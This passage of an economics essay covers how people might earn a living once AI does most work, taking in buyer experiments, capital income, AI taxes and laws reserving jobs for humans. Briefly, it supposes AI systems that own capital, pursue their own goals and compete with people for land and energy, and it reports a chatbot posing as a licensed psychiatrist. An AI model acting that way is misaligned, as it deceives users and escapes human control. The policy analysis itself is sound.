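Trammell's argument about new products is harder to answer. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people began buying new products such as cars and smartphones. The original Coca-Cola had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% today, although nobody else can sell it, because companies kept introducing other drinks. AI would presumably be good at inventing things to buy. Forethought also cites Joachim Hubmer's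 research on recent US history. Richer households spent a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive goods, as Imas's argument requires, but the labor share fell anyway because technology kept creating new uses for capital.

Imas accepts that labor's share of income may shrink and claims only that the relational sector would keep labor a substantial part of the economy. Wages could still rise while that share fell, as in Restrepo's model.

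Trammell wrote in a comment under Imas's essay that the rich have always spent more than the poor on human-intrinsic goods, but that the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero even though people are now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages. Imas replied that performers are the wrong example because teaching, care and hospitality are far bigger, and that human contact will be the main thing customers pay for once machines do the routine parts of those jobs. Imas added that medieval buyers had no automated alternatives, whereas rich buyers today have plenty and still choose human services. Trammell answered that today's middle class is richer than the medieval rich but arguably spends less on human-intrinsic goods, partly because there are so many other things to buy. The future middle class could likewise spend less on them than billionaires do now.

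Trammell conceded that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, the relational share of spending may have risen a lot. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much of a nurse's pay is for being a person and how much is for doing things that machines can't do yet. We can't tell from today's spending, because patients have never had to choose between a nurse and an equally good robot.

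### What buyers do when they know who made something

Experiments can test whether people prefer human work, at least when the work is creative. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments in which people judged the same work more harshly when they thought a machine had made it. In one of them, an AI label lowered people's ratings of a painting's beauty, profundity and worth. *Struggle Premium* (2026) reports a survey in which 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human. MIT Sloan describes a study with a slightly different result, in which people favored work they knew was made by a human but showed no dislike of work they knew was made by AI.

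The preference is much harder to find when people spend their own money. The Conversation's *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told some readers that a story was AI-generated and falsely told others that a person had written it. Readers who knew the story was AI-generated rated it lower but spent just as much time and money on it.

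The game market in *Creative destruction* is the most thorough test of this kind. It involved 1,025 people and more than 1,600 games, and buyers paid to play each game instead of a plain version of it. In the first round, they offered an average of 37 cents for games that people had designed and 47 cents for games that an AI had designed alone, even though the AI couldn't test or revise its games. Across the studies, AI games earned 6.8 cents more than human ones when buyers didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. That 0.8-cent difference could easily be chance. Buyers therefore showed no preference for human design, not even one too weak to make up for the lower quality.

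The researchers also recruited 180 professionals from creative industries, including game developers. The professionals' games were better than the amateurs' but worse than the AI's. Before seeing the AI's ideas, they had expected to beat it by 17 cents a game. Creative workers who feel safe from automation may be making the same mistake.

These results may not apply to other products. The human designers used an AI to write the code, so "human-made" meant less than it does for a hand-thrown pot. People may also care less about who made a game they play for a minute than about who made a wedding present. Still, the gap between what people say about human work and what they pay for it is a good reason to distrust surveys.

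Buyers also have to know what they are getting. Without labels, players put the chance that a human had designed a game at 59% for AI-designed games and 58% for human-designed ones. Columbia Business School reports that people also failed to tell AI pictures from human ones, even when they felt sure they could. It suggests that artists may be able to protect their prices by clearly distinguishing their work from AI's. But if a human label raised prices, sellers of machine-made goods would have a reason to fake it. A massage or a piano lesson is harder to fake, at least until robots can pass for people.

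### Chess players, judges and doctors

Even if most buyers don't care who designed a game, they may care who does other kinds of work. The economist Daniel Susskind thinks some work would stay with people because buyers prefer human work, and some because people believe a human ought to do it. Buyers might value the beauty of human work, the achievement behind it or the empathy of the person doing it.

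Chess is the clearest success. Human chess did fine after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2022 it was more popular than at any time since the world championship match of 1972. Kasparov later hoped that teams of a human and a machine would outplay machines alone, but that didn't last, and it's no longer clear that the human adds anything. The audience pays to watch a contest between people, so a stronger machine isn't a better version of the product. Few jobs are like this. In most, such as accounting, customers pay for the result rather than to watch a person work.

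The argument for a human judge is moral. Some people hold that only a human can take responsibility for sending someone to prison, or that a defendant deserves judgment from someone who shares the human condition. Suppose human judges wrongly convict 5 of every 100 innocent defendants and a machine wrongly convicts 1. Insisting on human judges then means sending four more of those innocent people to prison. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself for a machine to condemn a person can accept this, though perhaps not comfortably. But many people want human judges because they expect them to be fairer or to explain their decisions better, and they should change their minds if the machine becomes better at both. Defendants don't hire their judges, so the survival of human judges would depend on the law much more than on buyers' preferences.

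A doctor who is far worse than the machine is in the weakest position. If the doctor misses 10 cancers in every 100 and the machine misses 1, very few patients would choose the doctor's diagnosis, however pleasant the doctor is. They might still want a person with them when they hear the result. A machine can recognize that a patient is frightened, but there is no sign that it feels anything in response, and some patients will want someone who does. Human work in medicine would then shift from diagnosing patients to comforting them. Comforting a patient is hard to do well, but it doesn't take ten years of medical training, so many more people could compete for the job and it would probably pay less than a doctor earns now.

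Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School have studied whether people object to AI at work because it performs poorly or on principle. The distinction matters because better AI removes objections to poor performance. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, presents the research as a challenge to the idea that better and cheaper AI will simply lead to widespread automation. People mostly accept AI in many jobs, but consider some occupations morally off-limits to it. According to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, Riley advises companies to consider where the public values a personal touch, because automating that work could put off customers even if the AI does it better.

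These attitudes are probably more durable than a general suspicion of AI, but they may not survive a large difference in price or quality. Survey respondents don't have to act on their answers. A parent who says that a machine should never look after children may still choose an excellent robot at $10 a day over a human nanny at $200. Tastes could also shift toward AI. People who grow up with music by AI might come to admire it because no human could have written it.

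### How many people could live from this demand

Estimates of the size of this market depend almost entirely on which jobs are counted. Imas includes education, care, hospitality and similar services, which together employ nearly 50 million people in the US. The wage bill for the arts, entertainment and recreation alone is less than 0.6% of GDP. The broader definition includes a lot of work that customers would happily leave to a machine, such as washing dishes and marking homework, while the narrower one excludes all the nurses and teachers whom people would miss.

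The number of jobs also depends on how many customers a worker can serve at once. Suppose 1,000 adults each want five hours a week one-to-one with a person such as a tutor, therapist or personal trainer. That is 5,000 hours of work, enough for 125 people working 40 hours a week. If they instead spend those five hours together at concerts by a ten-piece band, the musicians work 50 hours in total, a little over one full-time job (not counting rehearsals). If they watch a recording, the amount of work is close to zero. Care and teaching could therefore employ far more people than performance, even if customers spent as much time on each.

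Performance is also where a few stars would take most of the money. When millions of people can watch the same match, they have little reason to watch the hundredth-best player. Trammell raises the possibility that human work could keep a noticeable share of income only because of a few top entertainers, while everyone else's share dwindles. Personal services have less of this problem, because even the best therapist can see only so many patients a week. A star would need an audience that cares who did the work, but wouldn't necessarily have to do better work than a machine. In the game market of *Creative destruction*, no group of exceptional human designers made games that beat the AI's best.

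Workers who enjoy their jobs may also drive down their own pay. In the same experiment, 81% of the designers were willing to pay to have their game posted on a public website for other participants. This suggests that people could still find satisfaction in designing games after AI takes over most work, but would struggle to make a living from it. Similarly, a professional potter would have to compete with hobbyists who charge only for the clay.

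Human services also need customers who have money for luxuries. Imas is more worried about poorer countries, whose economies rely on making commodities for rich ones and whose people may not become rich enough to buy much relational work from one another. The same problem could arise within a rich country. In one version of Trammell's example, the average person has five units of machine goods and one unit of human work, and anyone with less than 38% of the average budget spends it all on machine goods. If most people were in that position, a nurse could have no paying patients even if people wanted human care.

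## Where the buyers' money would come from

Nurses, tutors and musicians can earn a living from one another as long as money keeps circulating among them. But they also need food, electricity and medicine. If machines make these more cheaply than people do, some of the money leaves the group with each purchase and has to be replaced from outside. A country that imports all its oil has a similar problem, because its people can't pay for the oil by selling services only to one another.

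Suppose people spend a fraction m of their income on machine-made goods and the rest on one another's services. They receive F from outside, for example as dividends or government payments, and H from selling services to one another. Their total income is F + H, and whatever they spend on one another's services is also what they earn from them, so

H = (1 − m)(F + H), which gives H = F(1 − m)/m.

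If people spend 30% of their income on the machine economy (m = 0.3) and receive $30 million a day from it (F), their spending on human-only industries (H) settles at $70 million a day. Their total income is then $100 million a day, and the $30 million they spend on the machine economy equals what they receive from it. If F stops, their income falls to $70 million in the next round of spending, then to $49 million, and to less than $3 million after ten rounds, as H approaches zero.

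A modest F can support a lot of human work if people buy little from the machines. With F still at $30 million, H is $270 million if m is 0.1 and $30 million if m is 0.5. But F limits how much food and energy people can buy as a group, however much they work for one another. If a million people each need $40 of machine-made goods a day to stay alive, $30 million isn't enough, even if they all have jobs. Without any F, they could still barter haircuts for piano lessons or print their own currency, but they couldn't pay for machine-made food.

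Money also leaves when people invest in machines. If they put another 30% of their income into new data centers, H falls from $70 million to $20 million. This may raise F later, but mainly for the people who could afford to invest.

### Whether the machine economy needs customers

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call it a fallacy that an economy needs consumers with wages. Output needs a buyer, but the buyer can be another business. Factories can make robots that build power plants that run more factories, with nothing left over for people to consume. The owners of the machines therefore wouldn't have to return money to consumers to keep selling their output. O'Reilly's *AI and the Next Economy* compares an economy where they don't return it to a body with heart failure, because profits collect in one place and the rest of the economy is starved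 of money. Human-only jobs, which Korinek and Juelfs call "nostalgic jobs", do need people to have enough income, but it can come from capital as well as wages.

The worry about lost customers makes more sense during the transition. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models a spiral in which a firm saves money by replacing workers with AI, the lost wages reduce other firms' sales, and those firms replace workers to protect their profits. The best-paid fifth of Americans account for an estimated 47–65% of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI can learn early. Investment income doesn't fully make up for lost wages, because people spend less of it. New jobs can stop the spiral if they appear fast enough. Chen calls the model a stress test rather than a forecast, and it assumes AI never learns 20–60% of tasks.

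A slump like this would give businesses a selfish reason to support payments to consumers. They would lose that reason once they sold mostly to other machine owners.

### Living without the machines

If people buy nothing from the machine economy (m is zero), none of their money goes to it, so they don't need any money from it. They can go on farming, building and nursing for one another as they did before AI. Restrepo uses this idea to argue that AI can't make people collectively poorer, since they could always set up a zone without it.

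The argument holds only if a small group of workers can produce as much per person as the whole economy did before. Ten thousand people could probably produce bread and haircuts at that rate, but not antibiotics or MRI scanners. The zone would have to be very large, or its residents would be poorer than they used to be.

They would also have to keep their land. Suppose a village farms land that earns $500 a hectare each year, and a data-center company offers to rent it for $5,000 a hectare. If the villagers are tenants, their landlord will probably accept. If they own the land they can refuse, but the village survives only if nearly all of them keep refusing, including the heirs who have moved away and the farmer who needs an expensive operation. Even then, taxes could drive them out. If the market value of the land rises from $10,000 to $100,000 a hectare, a 1% property tax rises from $100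 to $1,000 a hectare, twice what a hectare earns from farming. The villagers would have to pay it in money they can get only from outside the village.

Staying closed would take discipline as well. If the villagers made an exception only for cancer drugs and spent 5% of their income on them, half the village's money would be gone after 14 rounds of spending. To keep buying the drugs, they would have to sell something to the machine economy, and their land would probably be in most demand.

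The zone might also have to deal with AI systems that control their own property. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a booming AI economy beside a nearly stagnant human one. Inequality among people might eventually decline, but the two economies could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals. So the closed economy is a real fallback for people who own enough of these resources and can keep them, but most people who live in cities own none.

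### Income from investments and land

Barnett and colleagues expect people to have plenty of money without wages. They compare this future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens get pensions of at least $5,700 a month. In a fully automated world, machines would do the migrants' work and everyone would live like the citizens. They calculate that if US output grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, Social Security could pay everyone aged 18 or older more than $150,000 a year. They expect voters to demand something like this, because developed countries have raised public social spending from less than 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to 15–35% in the 21st.

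The essay is right that an economy that replaced all its workers and kept growing could easily afford to support them, though it is also partly a recruitment ad that ends by inviting software engineers to join Barnett and colleagues' automation company. But most of Qatar's welfare benefits go only to citizens, so living near great wealth doesn't guarantee a share of it. Barnett and colleagues admit that people who own almost nothing might lead dreary lives or even starve. They think this is unlikely for citizens of rich democracies, but most people in the world live without that citizenship.

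Investments alone would support far fewer people than Barnett and colleagues' full package. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. In the US, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no stock in 2022. If nearly all income came from capital, income would be about as unequal as wealth is now, or more so. That would exceed the highest national income coefficient on record, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

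Barnett and colleagues reply that even a little capital should be enough once the economy has grown so much. This could be true for people who own the right kind of capital. Korinek and Juelfs cite a 2019 survey in which 15% of US families owned stock directly, and the median holding among those families was about $25,000. At a 5% return, that pays $1,250 a year. If AI made the stock 20 times more valuable, the same return would be $25,000 a year, which a frugal person could live on, but a family with no stock would still get nothing.

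For many poorer families, the main asset is a house, and Trammell doubts that cheap houses will gain much value, because they are no use for making chips or robots and billionaires don't want them. The land underneath may not help either, since the price of a median US house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Owning a home saves a family rent, which lowers the wage it needs, but the family can't use the home itself to pay for a nurse.

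The gap could also widen over time. Private companies, which small investors usually can't buy into, have grown from 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 to 19%. And if everyone lives on investment income, the people who save the most end up with most of the wealth. This would hurt human-only industries, because more income would go to the people who spend the smallest fraction of it.

Land and natural resources earn less than 5% of all income, a share that has historically been fairly flat, as Growiec and colleagues note. They may be a safer source of income, since AI can't make more of them as easily as it makes software. If output is $80,000 per person, 5% is $4,000 a year. After a tenfold increase in output, it would be $40,000 at the same share, which is a good basic income if everyone gets an equal part. Without a tax or public ownership, the money would go to whoever holds the land,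 mines and water.

### Taxes and transfers

A government that wanted to spread the money more evenly would need a tax that keeps working as the economy changes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect taxes on wages to become less useful as the labor share falls. Taxes on consumption could replace them while people still buy most of what the economy produces. But owners who already have everything they want may put nearly all their profits into more machines, and a consumption tax would miss that money. The government would then have to tax the machines.

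Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking too much now leaves less for later. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. Suppose there is $1 trillion of AI capital and it would grow by 20% a year without the tax. A 4% tax raises $48 billion in the first year and about $85 billion in the fifth. A 50% tax raises $600 billion in the first year, but only $78 billion in the fifth, because the stock shrinks by 40% a year. The best rate depends a lot on people's preferences. If they care more about having similar amounts to spend each year, it rises to about 11% in this example. (The model takes for granted that the government can collect the tax, even from AI systems that own all the capital.)

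A tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, would be simpler. Growiec and colleagues expect it to matter less over time, because software can run on every available chip and so becomes abundant, while chips and robots remain scarce and earn most of the income. Korinek and Lockwood think token taxes could be useful in the meantime, but only on consumers' use, because taxing businesses' use would make production less efficient.

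Economists particularly like taxes on land, since people can't move it abroad or produce less of it to avoid the tax. Such a tax could pay for nurses in the cities, but it could also ruin a village that wants to live without AI. Protecting both would require an exemption for land that people farm themselves, with rules to prevent data-center owners from claiming it by doing a token amount of farming.

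The government could pay out the revenue as a basic income, an equal and unconditional payment to everyone. Paying every American $1,000 a month would have used almost all federal revenue in 2022, according to Korinek and Juelfs. They suggest starting with a small payment and letting it rise with non-labor income. The government could instead give everyone shares in the companies that own the machines, an idea called universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues find this promising because the payments would grow with the capital, whereas under a basic income, owners have a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. With universal basic capital, however, people must not be able to sell their shares, or those with urgent bills would do so and ownership would become concentrated again.

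A national scheme of either kind leaves out people in countries that own little AI. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that paying everyone in the world $100 a year would cost $790 billion, about as much as the ten most profitable companies earned in 2021. No international body can raise that much. Trammell argues that poor countries can't count on catching up either. In the past they did so by putting underused labor to work with imported equipment, but that labor is no longer an advantage when machines can do the work.

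### Selling to the owners, or to the machines

AI owners could also supply F by hiring people. Suppose 10,000 very rich owners each employ 500 tutors, cooks, gardeners and musicians, for a total of 5 million jobs. If these workers spend 70% of their pay on human services, and so do the people they pay, their spending supports almost 12 million more jobs at the same wage. This would be a big industry, but it would employ only a small share of the world's billions of workers. Most of the direct jobs would go to people who live near the owners or whom the owners happen to like. If an owner lost interest in a service, the people who provided it could lose their jobs, and so could others in their town who depended on their spending.

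AI systems with their own money would probably be worse customers. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, an AI that owns all the capital spends it on its own goals, and people get only what the government taxes away. Such an AI might want to buy people's land, but it would have no obvious reason to buy services like haircuts.

### When people can afford to stop working

If F is large and reaches nearly everyone, people can pay for human services, but they also have less reason to provide them. Korinek and Juelfs welcome this. They ask how a planner who cares equally about everyone would share out work as machines produce more. In their model, the least productive workers should stop first, and everyone receives the same income whether or not they work. Say a surgeon produces $500 a day, a clerk produces $50, and each would give up $100 to have the day free. The surgeon should work and the clerk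 should stay home. As everyone gets richer, extra goods matter less compared with free time, and eventually the surgeon should stop too. Many existing welfare systems instead push people with low productivity into jobs.

People who enjoy their work enough should carry on even if they produce nothing of value to anyone else, but they don't need a subsidy because they would do it anyway. Korinek and Juelfs would subsidize paid work only if it benefits other people, or if workers underestimate how much it benefits them. For example, a gardener who produces $5 of vegetables a day, enjoys the work as much as an extra $20, and values a free day at $40 will quit. But if the neighbors get $12 worth of company from the gardener each day, and the routine has health benefits worth $8 that the gardener overlooks, the work is worth $45 a day. A subsidy of $20 a day would then keep the gardener in the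 job.

Governments would struggle to measure these benefits, and people disagree about whether work is good for workers at all. Losing a job tends to harm people's health and family life, yet retirement on average makes them happier. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that much of the harm depends on the social context. They would support jobs for those who want them during the transition, but expect societies to find better ways to provide company and purpose in the long run. If a gardening club did people as much good as a gardening job, these benefits would no longer justify subsidizing the job.

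Outside income also raises the wage that human-only industries have to pay. A nurse with no other income may accept any job that covers living costs of $60 a day, but one who already gets $200 a day might want another $150 to work nights. Patients would then have to prefer a human nurse enough to pay the extra cost over a robot. Korinek and Juelfs count higher pay and better working conditions as benefits of a basic income, since employers have to compete with leisure. Plenty of people would still play music or teach chess for very little, but night shifts on a hospital ward might go to robots even if most patients would rather have a person.

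## Laws that reserve work for people, and the ways around them

A government could keep people on hospital night shifts by forbidding hospitals to replace them with robots. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued for such rules in his August 2026 essay *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. He calls the work set aside for people "Human Reserved". According to GeekWire, he compares this to a nature reserve, where people could build but choose not to because they would lose too much.

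Bill Gates would keep some jobs human even if AI did them better, which goes further than ordinary human oversight. Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026) points out that companies usually keep a "human in the loop" because AI makes mistakes, so they have less reason to keep the human as the AI improves.

Some of these jobs would stay human permanently. Gates thinks no robot could or should have replaced the people who cared for his father, who had Alzheimer's disease. He puts childcare and jury duty in the same category, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Human reserved’* (2026). Other jobs would be protected only for a while. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of the essay, Gates gives the example of a 55-year-old who has always worked in construction and can't easily start again in elder care.

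The two kinds of protection need different rules. To protect the builder, a government could close the trade to newcomers and let the rule expire when the last builder retires. To keep childcare human, it would have to ensure that young people still train for it. Countries may also choose differently. According to The National (2026), Gates said some countries might insist on human care for the elderly, while Japan, which has too few young people to provide it, may welcome robots.

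Gates doesn't think reserving work for people could save most jobs. He told Axios that 40% was "as high as I can get", and only at first and in "a very extreme form" of the idea. GeekWire reports that he used the chatbot Claude to explore ways of reaching that figure by spreading the work around through shorter workdays and earlier retirement. Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, and the law reserves 40% of those hours. That leaves 1,600 hours, or 16 per person. To earn as much as before, everyone would need two and a half times their old hourly pay, which customers or taxpayers would have to provide.

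Gates would also tax robots and AI tokens. He argues that the tax system favors machines, because employers pay payroll taxes on wages but can usually write off a robot right away. Employers can deduct wages too, so the clearest tax disadvantage of hiring a person is the payroll tax, of which the US employer's share is only 7.65%. Gates gives the example of a $20-an-hour worker who loses their job to a $10-an-hour robot. The worker costs $21.53 an hour with payroll tax, so a robot tax would have to exceed $11.53 an hour to save the job, more than doubling the robot's cost. Gates expects a tax to slow the change only "a little" and to raise money for retraining and a stronger safety net. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses from token taxes to keep production efficient, but Gates thinks a richer society can accept some inefficiency.

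He doesn't say who would choose the reserved jobs or how to stop companies from using robots in them anyway. Existing rules offer some clues, though most were written for other purposes.

### The rules that exist

Illinois has come close to reserving therapy for people. Since August 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has barred anyone from offering therapy to the public in the state, including through online AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI to book appointments, send bills and keep notes, but they need a client's written consent if the AI works from recorded sessions. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect emotions or make treatment decisions on its own. A violation can cost up to $10,000.

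Other states followed. In *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight counts seven states that ban AI therapy chatbots, but some of the bans are narrow. Tennessee's, for example, only prohibits advertising or presenting an AI as a qualified mental health professional, according to a review on an app maker's website (Moen, 2026, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*). Utah allows mental-health chatbots as long as they disclose that they are AI and the company doesn't sell what users type. California's governor vetoed a bill on AI therapy.

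Ordinary licensing law can also apply to AI. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, for practicing medicine without a license. One character, "Emilie", had claimed to be a psychiatrist and given an invalid license number. As Mondaq's *Character Flaw* notes, the state didn't rely on any law written for AI. The company says its characters are fictional and that it warns users about this.

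New York's Senate Bill S7263 would prohibit companies that run chatbots from giving "substantive" advice that the law reserves for licensed professionals, including doctors, nurses, engineers, architects and lawyers. Users could sue for the damage they suffered, and a company couldn't avoid liability by telling them they were talking to an AI. According to Yolin's *New York Bill Would Create Liability For Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (2026), the bill's sponsors want only human professionals to give professional advice. The bill reached the Senate floor in March 2026, according to Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026), but LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that it went to the Rules Committee on June 5. It has not become law, and a similar bill in Virginia never got past a committee.

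Liability under the bill might not keep this work human for long. Suppose a chatbot answers a million legal questions, and one answer in 10,000 causes $5,000 of damage. The company pays $500,000, or 50 cents per question. If a lawyer charges $200 for the same answer, the company can pay every claim and still charge far less. The payments also shrink as the AI makes fewer mistakes. The bill could still have a large effect at first, because companies unsure of what counts as "substantive" might block whole subjects to avoid lawsuits.

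California requires a person to make certain decisions. Its No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026, prohibits employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline someone. If software helps with the decision, a person has to check it and the employer has to tell the worker, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. The final bill left out protections for gig workers that an earlier version included. The same week he signed SB 947, Newsom signed a ban on lawyers handing core work entirely to AI. Another new law, AB 1979, bars AI from performing licensed clinical functions independently and requires medical providers who use its advice to exercise their own judgment, according to Holland & Knight.

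Courts can protect workers from dismissal without reserving their occupation. In a case that became public in 2026, a court in Hangzhou, China, ruled against a technology company that had dismissed a worker after AI took over the job. Adopting AI was the company's choice, so it didn't count as a change in circumstances that made the employment contract impossible to carry out. Such a ruling helps a worker who has a contract, but the company can leave the job empty when that worker retires, and a new company can use AI from the start instead of hiring anyone.

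Union contracts can protect a whole workplace, at least until they expire. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts have a contract until September 2030 that prohibits fully automated terminals. The previous contract defined full automation as machinery "devoid of human interaction", so it allowed cranes with remote operators. Film and television actors' 2023 contract, which ran until June 2026, required producers to get an actor's consent to create a digital replica and to pay for using it. Producers could create a synthetic performer who resembled nobody in particular, but they had to notify the actors' union and give it a chance to bargain.

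### A job or only a signature

How many jobs a rule protects depends on how much human time it requires per case. In Utah, for example, the company Nolla Health is allowed to use AI to prescribe acne medication from photographs of patients' faces. Physicians review every prescription at first. According to Holland & Knight, they may review as few as 10% by the final phase if they have agreed with the AI 95% of the time and it has missed none of the warning signs that should stop a prescription.

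For illustration, suppose a service issues 1,000 prescriptions a day and its doctors work eight hours.

| What the rule requires | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|
| A 15-minute consultation for every patient | 31 |
| A one-minute check of every prescription | 2 |
| A one-minute check of one prescription in ten | 0.2 |

All three cases involve a human, but the last rule provides less than two hours of work a day. Utah's pilot is a sensible way to test whether AI prescribes safely, but it also shows how a safety rule can phase out the human work it requires.

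Illinois's therapy law protects more jobs, because an hour of therapy still takes an hour of a therapist's time. Its stated purpose is to protect clients, and protecting jobs is a side effect. It doesn't protect the jobs of the clinic's receptionist or billing clerk.

Most of the remaining rules protect someone other than the person whose job AI might take. Pennsylvania sued to protect patients from a fake psychiatrist. California's No Robo Bosses Act protects workers from unfair dismissal, but a company could still dismiss a hundred people and give their jobs to AI, as long as a manager checks the recommendation and makes the decision. The manager's job isn't very safe either, since checking a recommendation takes much less time than supervising a team.

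The Workforce Stabilization Act, a bill by New York state senator Michelle Hinchey, would make employers assess the effect of AI on labor and apply for permission before adopting it, according to Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026). The requirement might preserve jobs at existing companies, but officials would have to decide what counts as adopting AI when it's already part of most office software.

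A simpler method is to limit how many cases one person can handle. Governments already do this in childcare, where a daycare center may have to employ one adult for every few children. A similar rule could limit a doctor to 30 diagnoses a day, or require that each take at least ten minutes. The clinic would then have to employ enough doctors to cover its patients, though the rule wouldn't guarantee that the doctors do anything useful.

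### Ways around the rules

The easiest way around a rule that requires a human is to hire someone who does almost nothing. The law firm Holland & Knight warns companies that human review may not protect them legally if it's nominal, comes too late or can't change the AI's recommendation. Regulators increasingly want records of independent judgment, but these are easy to produce if a doctor only has to click a box and type a sentence that an AI could write.

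Human review can become a formality even if nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose again that a doctor misses 10 cancers in every 100 and the AI misses 1. If the doctor overrules the AI whenever they disagree, patients get the doctor's worse results. A responsible hospital would therefore encourage the doctor to agree with the AI unless there was an unusually good reason not to. The doctor can improve on the AI only by catching some of its mistakes, which gets harder as the AI improves. A law requiring independent judgment would then lead to worse diagnoses.

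Companies can also avoid these laws by calling the work something other than therapy. Illinois exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. Colorado's law, in force since August 2026, exempts meditation, mood-tracking and other wellness tools that neither diagnose nor treat mental disorders, as long as they disclose that they don't replace clinical care, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI*. The exemptions are sensible, since few people would want the state to ban a meditation app. But an AI that helps a client sleep better after a divorce could do much the same work whether it is called a "sleep coach" or a therapist.

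New York's bill would be harder to avoid than a narrow rule that companies can get around by changing a label, because it covers advice regardless of what the company calls it. But Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and unauthorized practice begins. If a tenant asks how much notice a landlord has to give, the answer could be either. A rule this broad would make companies afraid to answer ordinary questions.

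Buyers may be able to get the work done abroad. Illinois can fine a clinic in Chicago, but it has little power over a foreign website with no staff or bank account in the state. Work that produces a file, such as a translation or the analysis of a scan, is easy to send overseas, where an AI can do it legally. Nobody can bathe a patient from another country without a robot in the room, so physical care is easier to reserve, though rich patients could still travel for treatment. (Reserving work in export industries is harder, because foreign rivals may not have to follow the rule.)

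Customers can often do without a provider. Illinois's law restricts those who provide or advertise therapy, so a person who tells a general-purpose chatbot about a panic attack isn't breaking it. Whether the chatbot's owner is breaking it may depend on whether the conversation counts as a service meant to improve someone's mental health. If the AI runs on the person's own computer, there may be no company to investigate. Self-service could also weaken rules that reserve legal work for lawyers. Americans can generally represent themselves in court, so even if only lawyers may represent others, a tenant could still bring arguments that an AI wrote.

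Some people will simply break the rules. A remote therapist could paste what a client says into a chatbot and read out the reply. An accounting firm could credit an AI's work to an employee. Like the players in *Creative destruction*, a client who receives a well-written report may be unable to tell who wrote it.

### Why evasion would become more tempting

Cheaper machines make all these methods more profitable. Suppose a therapy session costs $150 with a human and $100 with an AI. A clinic that secretly uses the AI saves $50 a session. If the AI's cost per session falls to $1, the clinic saves $149.

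Cheating pays when the savings exceed the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a $10,000 fine for each illegal session, the state can deter the clinic by catching just over 0.5% of sessions when the AI costs $100, or about 1.5% when it costs $1. These figures assume that each session is a separate violation, which Illinois's act doesn't specify. If the regulator treated a whole app as one violation, the savings from 68 sessions at the $1 price would cover the maximum fine.

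If a human session costs $300, a clinic can save almost $300 by illegally using a nearly free AI instead. The savings can't exceed the price of the human's work, but that price may rise if people with outside income demand more to keep working.

Customers may also want to take part. A clinic could charge $75 for an AI session, and both the clinic and the client would be better off than if they had obeyed the law, so neither would report the other. If the AI is also the better therapist, clients might look for clinics that break the law.

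### What detection would need

Regulators can catch public chatbots fairly easily. In the Character.AI case, Pennsylvania's investigators created accounts and started conversations about mental health, Mondaq reports. But this method depends on a company offering the service openly, so it wouldn't catch a clinic where a real therapist appears on the screen and an AI supplies the words.

Hidden use of AI might show up in a company's tax and payroll records. If a clinic bills for 2,000 fifty-minute sessions a week but employs ten therapists, each would have to work 167 of the week's 168 hours. AI would help inspectors compare these records across thousands of companies. This check works when a rule requires a lot of human time, but not when it requires only a signature, because one person can sign thousands of forms.

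To catch subtler cheating, inspectors would need to see what software a professional used and how long they spent on each case. Somebody would have to protect those records from tampering, and therapists and lawyers would have good reasons to object to these inspections, since they hold some of their clients' most private information. Physical work is easier to check in public places. A robot on a building site is hard to hide, but one that looks after children in a private home could go unnoticed unless the state inspects homes or controls the sale of robots.

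Regulators also need people with a reason to complain. California's No Robo Bosses Act meets this need well, because employers must inform the person who has just lost their job or been disciplined. Under New York's bill, the users who sued would be those harmed by bad advice. Neither method works when customers are happy with the AI. Human competitors do have a reason to report it, so professional associations could become important enforcers, but they could easily report competitors who have done nothing wrong.

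### Whether work should be reserved

Supporters of the therapy laws mainly worry about safety and accountability. According to Holland & Knight, companies settled five lawsuits in January 2026 from families who said chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides or severe mental health crises. Mental health experts in *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* (Chatlani) argue that people in danger need help from a professional bound by laws and regulations. A therapist can lose their license, and a client knows whom to hold responsible. This accountability requires the professional to have real control. If a doctor signs a thousand AI diagnoses a day, the law may only ensure that someone can be blamed for the errors.

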